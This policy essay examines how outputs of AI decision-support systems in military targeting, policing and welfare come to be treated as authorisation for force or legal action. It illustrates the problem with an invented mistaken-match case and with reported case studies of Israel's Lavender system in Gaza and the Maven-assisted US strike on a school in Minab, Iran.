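# Keeping AI decision-support outputs from being treated as authorisation for force or legal action

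## How advice from a machine differs from permission to act

A decision-support system is software that gives people information, scores or recommendations for a decision that is legally theirs to make. Armed forces use such systems to find and rank possible targets. Police use them to compare faces and number plates with databases, welfare agencies use them to look for overpayments, and some courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote in 2026 that the Pentagon was reportedly using AI to generate hundreds of target recommendations in Iran and to evaluate whether the strikes would be legal.

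An output is anything the software produces, such as an alert, a match, a score or a ranked list. An authorisation is permission for a specific act, given by someone with the legal power to give it. The approver is the person whose consent the act requires. People can easily tell an output from an authorisation on paper, but they confuse the two in an operations room or a benefits office. A person may then be killed, jailed or billed even though nobody with the power to authorise it did so.

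### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Most international debate about military AI has concerned autonomous weapons rather than decision support. Autonomous weapons select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated them. They need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two technologies in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). With an autonomous weapon, people decide in advance and in general terms what to target, for instance a type of target, and the weapon's sensors and software determine which particular object it hits. With decision support, a person interprets the output and makes the particular decision.

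An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system leads to harm only when a person accepts the output and acts on it. Designers of autonomous weapons therefore focus on limiting target type, area and duration, and on ways of stopping the weapon. Blanchard and Bruun argue that what matters for decision support is whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a bad output.

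Decision support can also be used at almost any stage, from drawing up target lists to assessing the damage afterwards, whereas an autonomous weapon operates only during a mission. A tool that ranks targets affects which ones the staff look at, well before anyone asks an approver for consent.

A change of settings can move a system from one category to the other. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages the selected target on its own. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the category depends more on configuration, rules of engagement and command than on anything intrinsic to the machine. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a panel at which Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, proposed a different test. She classes software as a decision-making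 system if it can connect its data processing to the use of force, whether or not a person stands in between. By that test, a Patriot counts as a weapon in both modes. Her test is more cautious because it covers every system in which a new setting could remove the operator.

### What an authorisation contains

Legal systems differ in what they ask of an order to strike, an arrest warrant or a debt notice. A sound authorisation nonetheless has six elements:

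- a person with the power to give it, either directly by law or by delegation
- a specified act, such as this strike on this building or the arrest of this man
- a legal basis, meaning a rule that allows the act in these circumstances
- grounds which that person has assessed, and not merely received
- a time limit, or at least a point at which someone must look at the facts again
- a record of who decided what, when, and on what information.

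Time limits and records are less strictly required than the other elements. In many places an arrest warrant stays open until police serve it or a court withdraws it, and a spoken order to fire is still an order. But the facts behind an authorisation can change, and without a record it is hard to show later that the other elements were present.

An output can be correct without settling whether an attack is lawful. Woodcock records an example from Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in which software detects the shape of a tank. The detection does not establish whether attacking that tank at that moment is lawful, which depends on the behaviour of the people there, the presence of civilians and many other factors. Davison called the output a "technical proxy" that supports a legal judgment but is never equivalent to one.

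Even if the detection is right and a tank is at those coordinates, that does not settle who may order a strike, with what weapon, or until when. Raising the detector's accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent would not settle these questions either. It would give the approver stronger evidence, but evidence bears on only one of the six elements, the grounds, and counts there only once the approver has weighed it. Likewise, if software that evaluates legality returns "lawful", that result is one more output for a person to assess.

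The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) derives the distinction between advice and permission from existing law. People must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful, and they remain accountable for those determinations. The ICRC takes the same view of detention in armed conflict, where only human authorities can properly decide whether to hold someone and for how long. It does not object to decision-support tools themselves. Some armed forces already compute estimates of civilian casualties, which commanders use as one source of information among several.

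### From nomination to strike, and from alert to arrest

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, sets three main requirements for anyone planning an attack. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires them to take constant care and feasible steps to spare civilians, including verifying the target.

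Armed forces fit these judgments into a targeting cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out US doctrine, divides the cycle into six phases. The commander sets objectives and guidance; staff develop and prioritise targets; staff match capabilities to each target; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the mission; and analysts assess the result. A target enters the cycle as a nomination, which is a proposal to consider a person or object. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* puts vetting, validation, listing and prioritisation after nomination, in that order. Vetting checks the intelligence behind the proposal, and validation checks whether the target fits the commander's guidance and the law.

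US targeting doctrine defines a "target" as an entity or object "considered for possible engagement or action", so calling something a target does not authorise action against it. The commander may delegate both validation and approval of the final priority list, so the approver is often someone lower in the chain of command. A military lawyer advises on the law and the rules of engagement. For targets of opportunity, which the staff did not select in the current cycle, US forces use a quicker procedure called dynamic targeting, normally within the current 24 hours of operations.

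Civilian procedures vary more. When a roadside camera reads a number plate that appears on a list of stolen cars, police have an investigative lead, which justifies further inquiry but not an arrest. Officers then look for other evidence. If it meets the legal threshold, which in the United States is probable cause, a judge issues a warrant or an officer makes an arrest under a power the law confers directly. When two sets of records at a benefits agency don't match, an official should ask the recipient about it, determine under the statute whether a debt exists, and only then send a notice, which the recipient can contest. In a criminal court, a risk score is one item in the judge's file, and the judge decides the sentence after hearing both sides.

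### Four routes from output to permission

An output can take the place of an authorisation because somebody approved it in advance. A commander might permit troops to attack anyone whose score exceeds a threshold, or an agency head might order a demand letter for every mismatch above a certain sum. People inside an organisation find this kind of general approval hard to object to, because someone with the power to decide did make a decision. But that person assessed, at best, the system, and no approver has considered the grounds for acting against any particular person on the list. The arrangement closely resembles Blanchard and Bruun's description of an autonomous weapon, in which a person makes a general decision beforehand and software fills in the particulars.

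Some general approvals are still defensible. For example, a ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile cannot deliberate over each one. Whether a general approval is defensible depends mostly on how narrowly the approver defines the class of targets. The limits that the ICRC wants for autonomous weapons are a reasonable guide to how narrow the class should be. They would allow only targets that are military by nature, for a limited time, in a limited area, with no civilians present.

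More often, someone approves each case but does so without checking. One cause is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. According to the ICRC, the bias is particularly pronounced under pressure and stress, which are present in most decisions to use force. The ICRC calls someone who launches an attack based solely on a system's output "a human rubber stamp". Blanchard and Bruun go further, arguing that when operators passively approve recommendations, the armed force is using its decision-support system as a de facto autonomous weapon.

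Telling approvers to be more sceptical will not do much if they have no time. Klonowska pointed out that the same person with the same tool works quite differently with one hour to decide than with five. Jurriaan van Diggelen, who studies how military personnel work with machines, contrasted a display that gives only the top-scoring action with one that sets out the advantages and drawbacks of several, which leaves the user better placed to catch a mistake. He added that users may have no time to read long explanations. Klonowska also raised a problem that is harder to solve through design. She argued that talk of human "control" assumes a person who judges the situation independently, when in practice nobody can separate the machine's influence from the human's. If she is right, the software that selects what to show approvers also partly shapes their own assessment of the grounds.

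Sometimes no one approves an output because other software acts on it automatically. Blanchard and Bruun report that developers in some experimental programmes have connected decision support to fire-control systems so that the AI can cue a weapon for the user. The civilian equivalent is a program that calculates a debt and sends the demand for payment. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and can instruct other systems, make such connections easier to build, but engineers can add technical controls that require approval. The ICRC would prohibit connections that feed outputs directly into weapons that attack people autonomously.

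The remaining way advice gets mistaken for permission is that an output loses its caveats as it passes between systems or offices. This is the hardest one for any single person to notice.

### How a possible match becomes "confirmed"

In an invented case, an army is looking for a white pickup truck that an armed group used in an attack. Image-recognition software scans drone video showing 2,000 other white pickups in a day and wrongly flags one per cent of them, which makes 20 false alerts. If the right truck also drives past and the software flags it, one of the 21 alerts is correct. Without further evidence, any given alert therefore has at best about a 5 per cent chance of being right. One of them reads "possible match, similarity 0.82, rear of vehicle obscured". The 0.82 measures how alike two images are, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for an 82 per cent chance that this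 is the truck.

The alert goes to an intelligence database whose form has fields for the vehicle, the place and the time, but none for a similarity score or a remark about the view. The new entry reads "match: vehicle 14", and the original wording remains in an attachment that few people will open.

A third system assembles candidate targets for the approver. Its developers programmed it to display "confirmed" when two records agree. The drone alert and the database entry agree because one is a copy of the other, but the approver's screen shows "vehicle 14, confirmed, 2 sources".

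Nobody has confirmed the match, and the chance that this is the right truck is still at best about 5 per cent, although all three systems worked as their makers intended. An approver who reads that screen and consents may not be showing automation bias, since the screen contains no contrary evidence to ignore. Zhou and Greipl, writing on the ICRC's law and policy blog in 2024, warned that a single error can compound or cascade when many decision-support systems build on one another. Here the first system made no error in the ordinary sense, because "possible match" was a fair description. The problem came from a missing field and a rule that counted records instead of original sources. To prevent it, the developers would have to keep the original wording and source through every transfer, and reserve "confirmed" for an entry by a named person who had checked the alert against other evidence.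 Police databases that exchange alerts could go wrong in the same way.

### The worry about a "permission structure"

Some observers doubt that the line between advice and permission is holding. In *At the Intersection of AI and Foreign Policy*, a 2026 interview in The Foreign Service Journal, the journalist Kelsey Atherton described a long-standing fear that military AI works as "a permission structure, possibly untraceable and likely unaccountable". In American politics, where the term originated, a permission structure is an arrangement that lets people do what they would otherwise find hard to justify. The fear is mainly that a machine-made list makes it easier to consent and harder to assign blame, rather than that software will give orders. Atherton observed that the laws of war already account for people who issue bad orders or act on bad intelligence. As evidence of the danger, he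 cited +972 Magazine's 2024 reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants; the Israeli military denied that any kill list existed. *Warification and the Illusion of Precision*, from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, gives a similar account of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by helping analysts with drone footage and grew to cover the whole targeting cycle.

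A writer for the legal site Lawfare took the opposite view after a strike on an Iranian elementary school in March 2026, arguing that the problem was the Defense Department's own conduct, not whether AI had a place in the process. Misidentification is not new. In August 2021 it led to a US strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

Both can be right. Zhou and Greipl note that decision support cannot improve a targeting policy that breaks the law, and may only spread the policy's effects faster and more widely. In each of the four routes, people let the output be treated as permission by issuing the blanket order, setting a pace that left no time to check, writing the rule for "confirmed", or connecting the output to a weapon. Whether the result is also untraceable depends on the records they kept. Atherton's description would fit if there were no logs, but with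 logs from all three systems, an investigator could find the exact transfer at which the pickup's "possible match" changed.

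## Lavender in Gaza: general approval of a machine-made target list

Some of the most detailed allegations that an army gave general approval to a machine's output concern Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. All six had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked directly with AI that generated targets. The military denies the central claims.

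### From scores to a list

According to the officers, adding a person to the assassination list in earlier wars took a long time because an officer had to cross-check evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address, and find out when he was at home. The list held a few dozen names. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a target, whatever his rank. Analysts had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were, so the army turned to Lavender.

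Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, call the method positive-unlabelled learning. Developers start with a small set of confirmed militants, the "positives". Everyone else is unlabelled, because nobody has established whether they are militants or civilians. The program finds patterns the confirmed militants share and scores everyone else by how closely they match.

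A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. He writes that a person's rating could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, replaced their phone every few months or changed address often. None of these is a hostile act, and civilians in a war zone also lose phones and move house.

A score put someone on the list only if it passed a threshold that people chose. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower threshold. A man could therefore become a target overnight without having done anything. At times the definition of a Hamas operative was so broad that the list filled with police and civil defence workers. Another source said the developers had included civil defence workers in the training data, which would raise the scores of civilians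 with similar communication patterns.

B. said the list peaked at 37,000 people and that the number kept changing with the threshold. The figure counts people marked as potential targets, not people attacked. B. spoke of killing "thousands", but none of the officers gave an exact count.

### Gospel and Where's Daddy?

Lavender produced names, while a separate system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposed buildings and other structures. To bomb a person, the army also needed to know where and when to strike. The officers said that software linked each person to a family home, and that tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted a targeting officer when the person entered it. The officer then marked the house for bombing. One source said he had once added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

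An alert that someone is at home may be out of date within minutes. One officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m., as the alert indicated. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. without anyone checking again. By then the man had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building.

### The sample check and the approval

For about the first two weeks of the war, officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. On that basis, the sources said, the army approved automatic adoption of Lavender's lists. Officers no longer had to ask why the software had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence. Abraham writes that the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's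 output as an order.

If the account is accurate, once someone with authority had assessed the system, nobody had to assess the grounds for attacking any particular junior suspect. The reported approval also covered people across Gaza, usually at home with their families, which is a far wider class of targets than the ICRC's proposed limits for autonomous weapons would allow. If officers kept lowering the threshold after the sample check, they widened that class beyond what the staff had tested.

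The officers disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One, E., said it took place only in the first week or two of the war, which is roughly when others say the approval began. Another said officers put everyone marked by Lavender into the tracking systems only some weeks later, when ground brigades entered Gaza. They may have seen different parts of the operation, but their accounts don't show how many strikes the approval covered.

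### Twenty seconds for each name

For junior suspects, the only check an officer still made on the person was to confirm that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the military wings have no women. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". He said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, which listening for a male voice would not catch.

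At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. Ten officers on eight-hour shifts could finish them within three days. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, the officers would have approved about 3,700 people who did not belong on the list. At an hour per name, the same reviews would occupy 100 analysts for more than six weeks. These figures indicate scale and are not a count of what happened, because the 20 seconds is one officer's estimate and the 10 per cent comes from one sample.

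B.'s permission to bomb still depended on an assessment of the expected civilian harm. According to the sources, the army also relied on an automated estimate and a limit set in advance for that assessment.

### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian, with which +972 had shared the officers' accounts, that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and not a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF also denied using any AI that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one.

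In a longer statement (2024, updated October 2026), the IDF says that an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander other than the officer who identified it decides whether to strike. It also says that neither Lavender nor Gospel may be the sole basis for identifying a target.

Both sides agree that Lavender exists and that analysts use it to sort intelligence about people in Gaza. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two sides disagree about whether Lavender scored people, whether officers adopted its results without checking them independently, and whether commanders set in advance how many civilian deaths were permitted.

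The military itself has provided some evidence against the denial on scoring. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set the threshold. The tool may not have been Lavender, and he stressed that people make the final decisions, but his description is hard to reconcile with a denial that the IDF use any AI of this kind.

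The IDF mostly describe what their rules require, while the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be true if officers ignored the rules or superiors waived them. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when and where the IDF used the tools or how far the IDF combined them with other intelligence. Similarly, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the IDF give them access to the systems.

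In a statement quoted in NE Herald's *Lavender and Gospel*, the IDF said its goal for Gospel was "a complete match" between the software's recommendation and a person's identification. Excellent software would produce that agreement, but so would analysts who approved every recommendation. To tell which was happening, the IDF would need cases in which analysts reached a view before they saw the recommendation.

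### What 90 per cent accuracy leaves open

A sample check estimates what share of a list is correct. If the staff checked 300 names and found 90 per cent of them right, the usual margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way. On a list of 37,000, that means between roughly 2,400 and 5,000 wrong names. A larger sample would narrow the range but would not show which names are wrong. To find those, an analyst needs facts about each person, such as who is using the phone now, what work he does, and whether he left Hamas years ago.

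The figure also applies only to the threshold in force when the staff drew the sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 people score above the threshold and 90 per cent of them are militants, so 2,000 names are wrong. Commanders then lower the threshold, which adds 17,000 people, of whom only 70 per cent are militants. That adds 5,100 wrong names, for a total of 7,100, or 19 per cent of the list. An officer who still relied on the original check would expect about half that many mistakes. Error rates normally rise in this way when staff lower a threshold.

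The result also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. They checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also governed Gaza and employed police and ministry staff. One of Abraham's sources asked whether "operative" covers someone who helps Hamas without pay or used to belong to it. If the checkers defined affiliation loosely, fewer than 90 per cent of the names were lawful targets.

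### The presumption of civilian status

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Israel has not joined the protocol, and states disagree about how far the presumption binds them as customary law. They also disagree about how much doubt is enough, and no treaty sets a percentage. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment.

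Even on the British reading, someone must first make an assessment. In the practice the officers describe, nobody looked at the evidence about a junior suspect, so nobody could resolve a doubt or act on one. The army knew that roughly one name in ten was wrong and accepted that error rate. One source said officers "treated statistically" the mistakes they knew would occur. But the presumption protects each person whose status is in doubt, even if most of the names on the list are correct.

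The duty to take precautions supports the same conclusion. How much verification is feasible depends heavily on the time available. Soldiers under fire may have seconds, but a suspect asleep at home is not an immediate threat, so an analyst can usually spend an hour finding out who is using his phone. Commanders could object that he may be in a tunnel by morning and they would lose the chance to attack him. That risk is real and is a reason to check quickly, but it doesn't establish that he is a militant.

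The IDF maintain that a member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, and one of the officers, A., agreed that killing a Hamas soldier is clearly permitted. The disagreement is over how the army decided who was a member. Woodcock and Rehak argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of humanitarian law, but their analysis draws on the same journalism, so it does not independently confirm what the officers said.

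### Casualty limits set in advance

Two of the sources said that during the first weeks of the war the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, without weighing individual cases. It authorised more than 100 for some senior commanders. B. recalled that the army lowered the limit for junior suspects to five after the first week, which made it hard to attack a man whose whole family was at home, and then raised it again.

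Commanders have to judge proportionality for each attack. A preset limit on expected civilian deaths can help if strikes expected to exceed it must be referred to someone more senior. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the US-led campaign against Islamic State, said that he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike that might kill 15 civilians. For low-level commanders, the limit was typically zero. According to the Israeli officers, by contrast, a strike under the limit needed no further justification.

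A single limit for all junior suspects applies equally to very different attacks. Suppose one suspect guards a warehouse, another commands a rocket crew, and each lives with 12 civilians. A limit of 15 permits both strikes, although the first offers far less military advantage. The expected advantage also shrinks with uncertainty, which a fixed limit does not take into account. If there is a 90 per cent chance that a man is a militant and an 80 per cent chance that he is at home, the chance that the strike will hit a militant is 72 per cent.

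The estimate of civilians in each house was rough. According to the sources, software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half had left, it counted five people in a house that had held ten. But some houses were empty by then and others held several displaced families, so the software could have estimated a neighbourhood's population well and still been badly wrong about the house the air force was about to bomb.

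A limit on deaths per strike also doesn't cap the total. Fifteen deaths for each of 37,000 names would come to 555,000, nearly a quarter of Gaza's population. Gaza's Health Ministry recorded far fewer deaths from the whole war, just over 72,000 by February 2026, according to Ben Daniel (2026) in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. He argues that when an army produces targets by the thousand, examining attacks one at a time reveals almost nothing about the overall result.

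The IDF deny that they assess harm by category. They say their procedures require them to assess the expected advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually, using all reasonably available information.

### The case for such systems

B. himself defended the system's consistency. Everyone in the operations room had lost people on 7 October, he said, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Software applies the same criteria to every name, however long the list. It can also search far more intelligence than an analyst can, and may find evidence that clears a suspect. The IDF told the Washington Post, as The Jerusalem Post reported, that the tools had made its human-led process more accurate and minimised collateral damage. Another officer argued that in a war there is no time to investigate every junior militant.

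The officers gave no error rate for analysts working without Lavender. If those analysts were wrong more than 10 per cent of the time, adopting its lists may have lowered the error rate.

The number of errors could still rise steeply even if the error rate fell. An error rate of 20 per cent on a list of 50 senior commanders gives ten wrong names, whereas 10 per cent on a list of 37,000 gives 3,700. Software also repeats its errors, so a method that assumes the person carrying a phone is its owner will make that mistake in every family that shares phones. People still chose the threshold, the casualty limit and the timing of strikes. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and consistent scoring does not protect against such pressure.

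The IDF's argument is strongest when an analyst uses Lavender to find relevant material and then judges it independently. Better access to intelligence could well make that analyst more accurate, but it doesn't justify skipping the judgment. Time was short partly because the IDF decided to pursue every junior member at once. If it could not check 37,000 people, it could have attacked fewer of them.

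### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A yearbook article from a Barcelona institute, IEMed (2025), drew on the earlier investigations for its account of Lavender and Gospel. New testimony came in September 2026 with the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Israeli military's acronym for collateral damage. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) write that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. They had already published some of the testimony in +972's earlier investigations, so the 24 overlap with the six from 2024.

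One officer in the film said he had approved strikes on hundreds of homes knowing that families were inside, going about their normal lives. He said the objective was "to destroy". In such cases the approver already knew what a careful check would have shown. Abraham and Szor conclude that the killing of civilians was intentional. If they are right, better verification of Lavender's names would have saved people listed by mistake, but not families whose deaths commanders had already accepted.

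The IDF rejected the film's allegations and objected that nobody can verify who the anonymous witnesses are or whether they served. In Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026), the military called that claim "completely false". It later denied letting AI select targets or ignoring the outcomes of strikes, as Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. The denial about outcomes conflicts with the 2024 sources, who said the army had stopped checking whom it had killed in attacks on junior suspects. The witnesses understandably asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, but this makes their accounts harder to test. If the IDF kept audit records of what analysts opened before they approved a name, those records would be better evidence than either side's statements.

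Ben Daniel also describes political pressure for more targets. Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, told ministers that the air force had hit 1,500 targets in the first two days of the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November, 35 days into the war, the army said it had attacked 15,000, or about 430 a day. Ben Daniel argues that AI supplied the missing targets and made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. The total includes buildings as well as people, and he does not show how many of the targets came from Lavender. But Halevi's answer indicates that the need for approval still limited the number of strikes in the first days of the war. If the officers' account is right, the general approval removed much of that limit for junior suspects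 about two weeks later.

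## The strike on the school in Minab and the Maven targeting system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a US missile strike destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. US military records still listed the building as part of a naval base. Journalists have worked out much of how it became a target, mostly from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation. None of their accounts describes a general approval like the one Israeli officers described for Lavender. The US procedure called for review by staff and approval by a commander, but it did not prevent the strike on the school.

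### How Maven proposes a target

People use the name Maven for two things, according to Shabibi (2026), who wrote *Maven's dawn* for Airwars, a London group that records civilian deaths in war. One is a set of computer-vision programs that detect objects such as vehicles in drone video and satellite images. The other is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that shows those detections on one screen with data from other sources.

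According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), Maven takes in surveillance, logistics, sensor and intelligence data. As planners prepared for Iran, it suggested targets, gave their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. The US version ran partly on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Because Maven now covers the whole targeting cycle, it may also help staff choose weapons, but the accounts of Minab concern the choice of target.

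The information a planner can get from Maven about a building depends on what someone has recorded about it. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential enemy locations. Each has a reference number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current.

A former senior defence official told the Post that after Maven suggests a target, a person nominates it, legal advisers review it and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East. He said in March that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, and that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

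Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports a claim by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then ran the intelligence agency in charge of Project Maven, that a targeting team of 20 had outperformed the 2,000-person cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, far fewer people look at each target before it reaches the commander, even if the same commander approves it.

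Maven's object recognition has a poor record. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven was correct less than 30 per cent of the time. These figures are old, and they have little bearing on Minab because the database had the building's location right but was wrong about what the building was.

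### A school with a military label

The school building once stood inside a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers had been removed, and the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The Post found an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017.

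A US intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst recorded it in a digital tool that was not connected to the authoritative target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited the same reporting in a July letter to the Pentagon. Writing separately, Senator Kaine (2026) complained that the military had kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target.

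The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. People briefed on the preliminary findings told the Times that the DIA's "target coding" labelled the building military when the agency passed information about it to Central Command.

In the invented example of the white pickup, an alert lost its caveat as it moved between systems. At Minab, the analyst's correction never entered the system planners used, so a planner who opened the entry had no way to learn that anyone had questioned it.

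### The warnings that commanders bypassed

Planners did, however, have a more general warning. CNN reported in July that both databases carried notices that intelligence on Iranian targets was out of date. According to Common Dreams, which relayed the report, the notices told senior officers that the information "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets. They were therefore visible to the people preparing the list.

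In a later CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen writes that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

According to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), a Chinese news agency's summary of CNN's reporting, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to supply targets quickly. Analysts had time to update only the entries they considered most urgent, which were mobile targets such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries, including the school's, went forward unrevised, some with information ten years old.

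EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg. They said that military records still labelled the site a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day.

It is unclear who approved the strike. One person told the Post that the building was on the list as a factory and was an approved target. Another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but his remark does not show what that person had checked.

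### The strike and the number of dead

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and teachers in Minab called parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the school was struck at around 10:45, but a father told the Post he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. Video appears to show a Tomahawk cruise missile, which neither Iran nor Israel has, striking nearby. A preliminary US inquiry found the United States responsible.

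Counts of the dead differ. The best supported is Airwars', because it rests on names. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that Airwars has identified 157 victims by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under, and puts the total between 157 and 168. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 dead and found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156, including 120 children. According to the Associated Press, Iranian state media reported around 150 dead by the next day and 168 soon afterwards. In March, the Post attributed a figure of at least 175 to Iranian state media. CNN gives 168 as the number of children alone, plus 14 adults, which would make 182.

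### Old data, trust in Maven and missing staff

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans for the strike, although many people had blamed AI in the first days. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had drawn up targets in Iran for decades, and that he would have been surprised if the building had not already been on a list. If so, the mistake in Maven was one that people had made years earlier and had several chances to correct.

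Bloomberg's sources also said that some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. That would be automation bias, and the way the system presents a target may encourage it. An analyst who opens a ten-year-old database entry can see its age, but can easily mistake the same entry for current intelligence when it appears with coordinates and a priority rank on a list Maven compiled that morning.

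Others point to cuts in the Pentagon's work to protect civilians. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, describes a Pentagon strategy, launched in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the strategy in 2025. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine that year. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's assessments of civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Bloomberg reported that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the strike.

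These explanations are compatible if the strike had more than one cause. The label went out of date about ten years before the war, the cuts came in 2025, and staff relied on Maven in the final weeks. Each failure also made the others more dangerous. An outdated label does no harm if someone checks it, and relying on Maven is less dangerous when a separate team is looking for schools.

If the entry had been corrected, Maven would have had no naval building to recommend. If commanders had heeded the warnings, an analyst with a recent satellite image would very probably have seen the playground. The effect of the staff cuts is less certain. Bryant said people in the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date when he worked there, so the cuts interrupted work to correct it, but the centre might not have reached Minab in time even without them.

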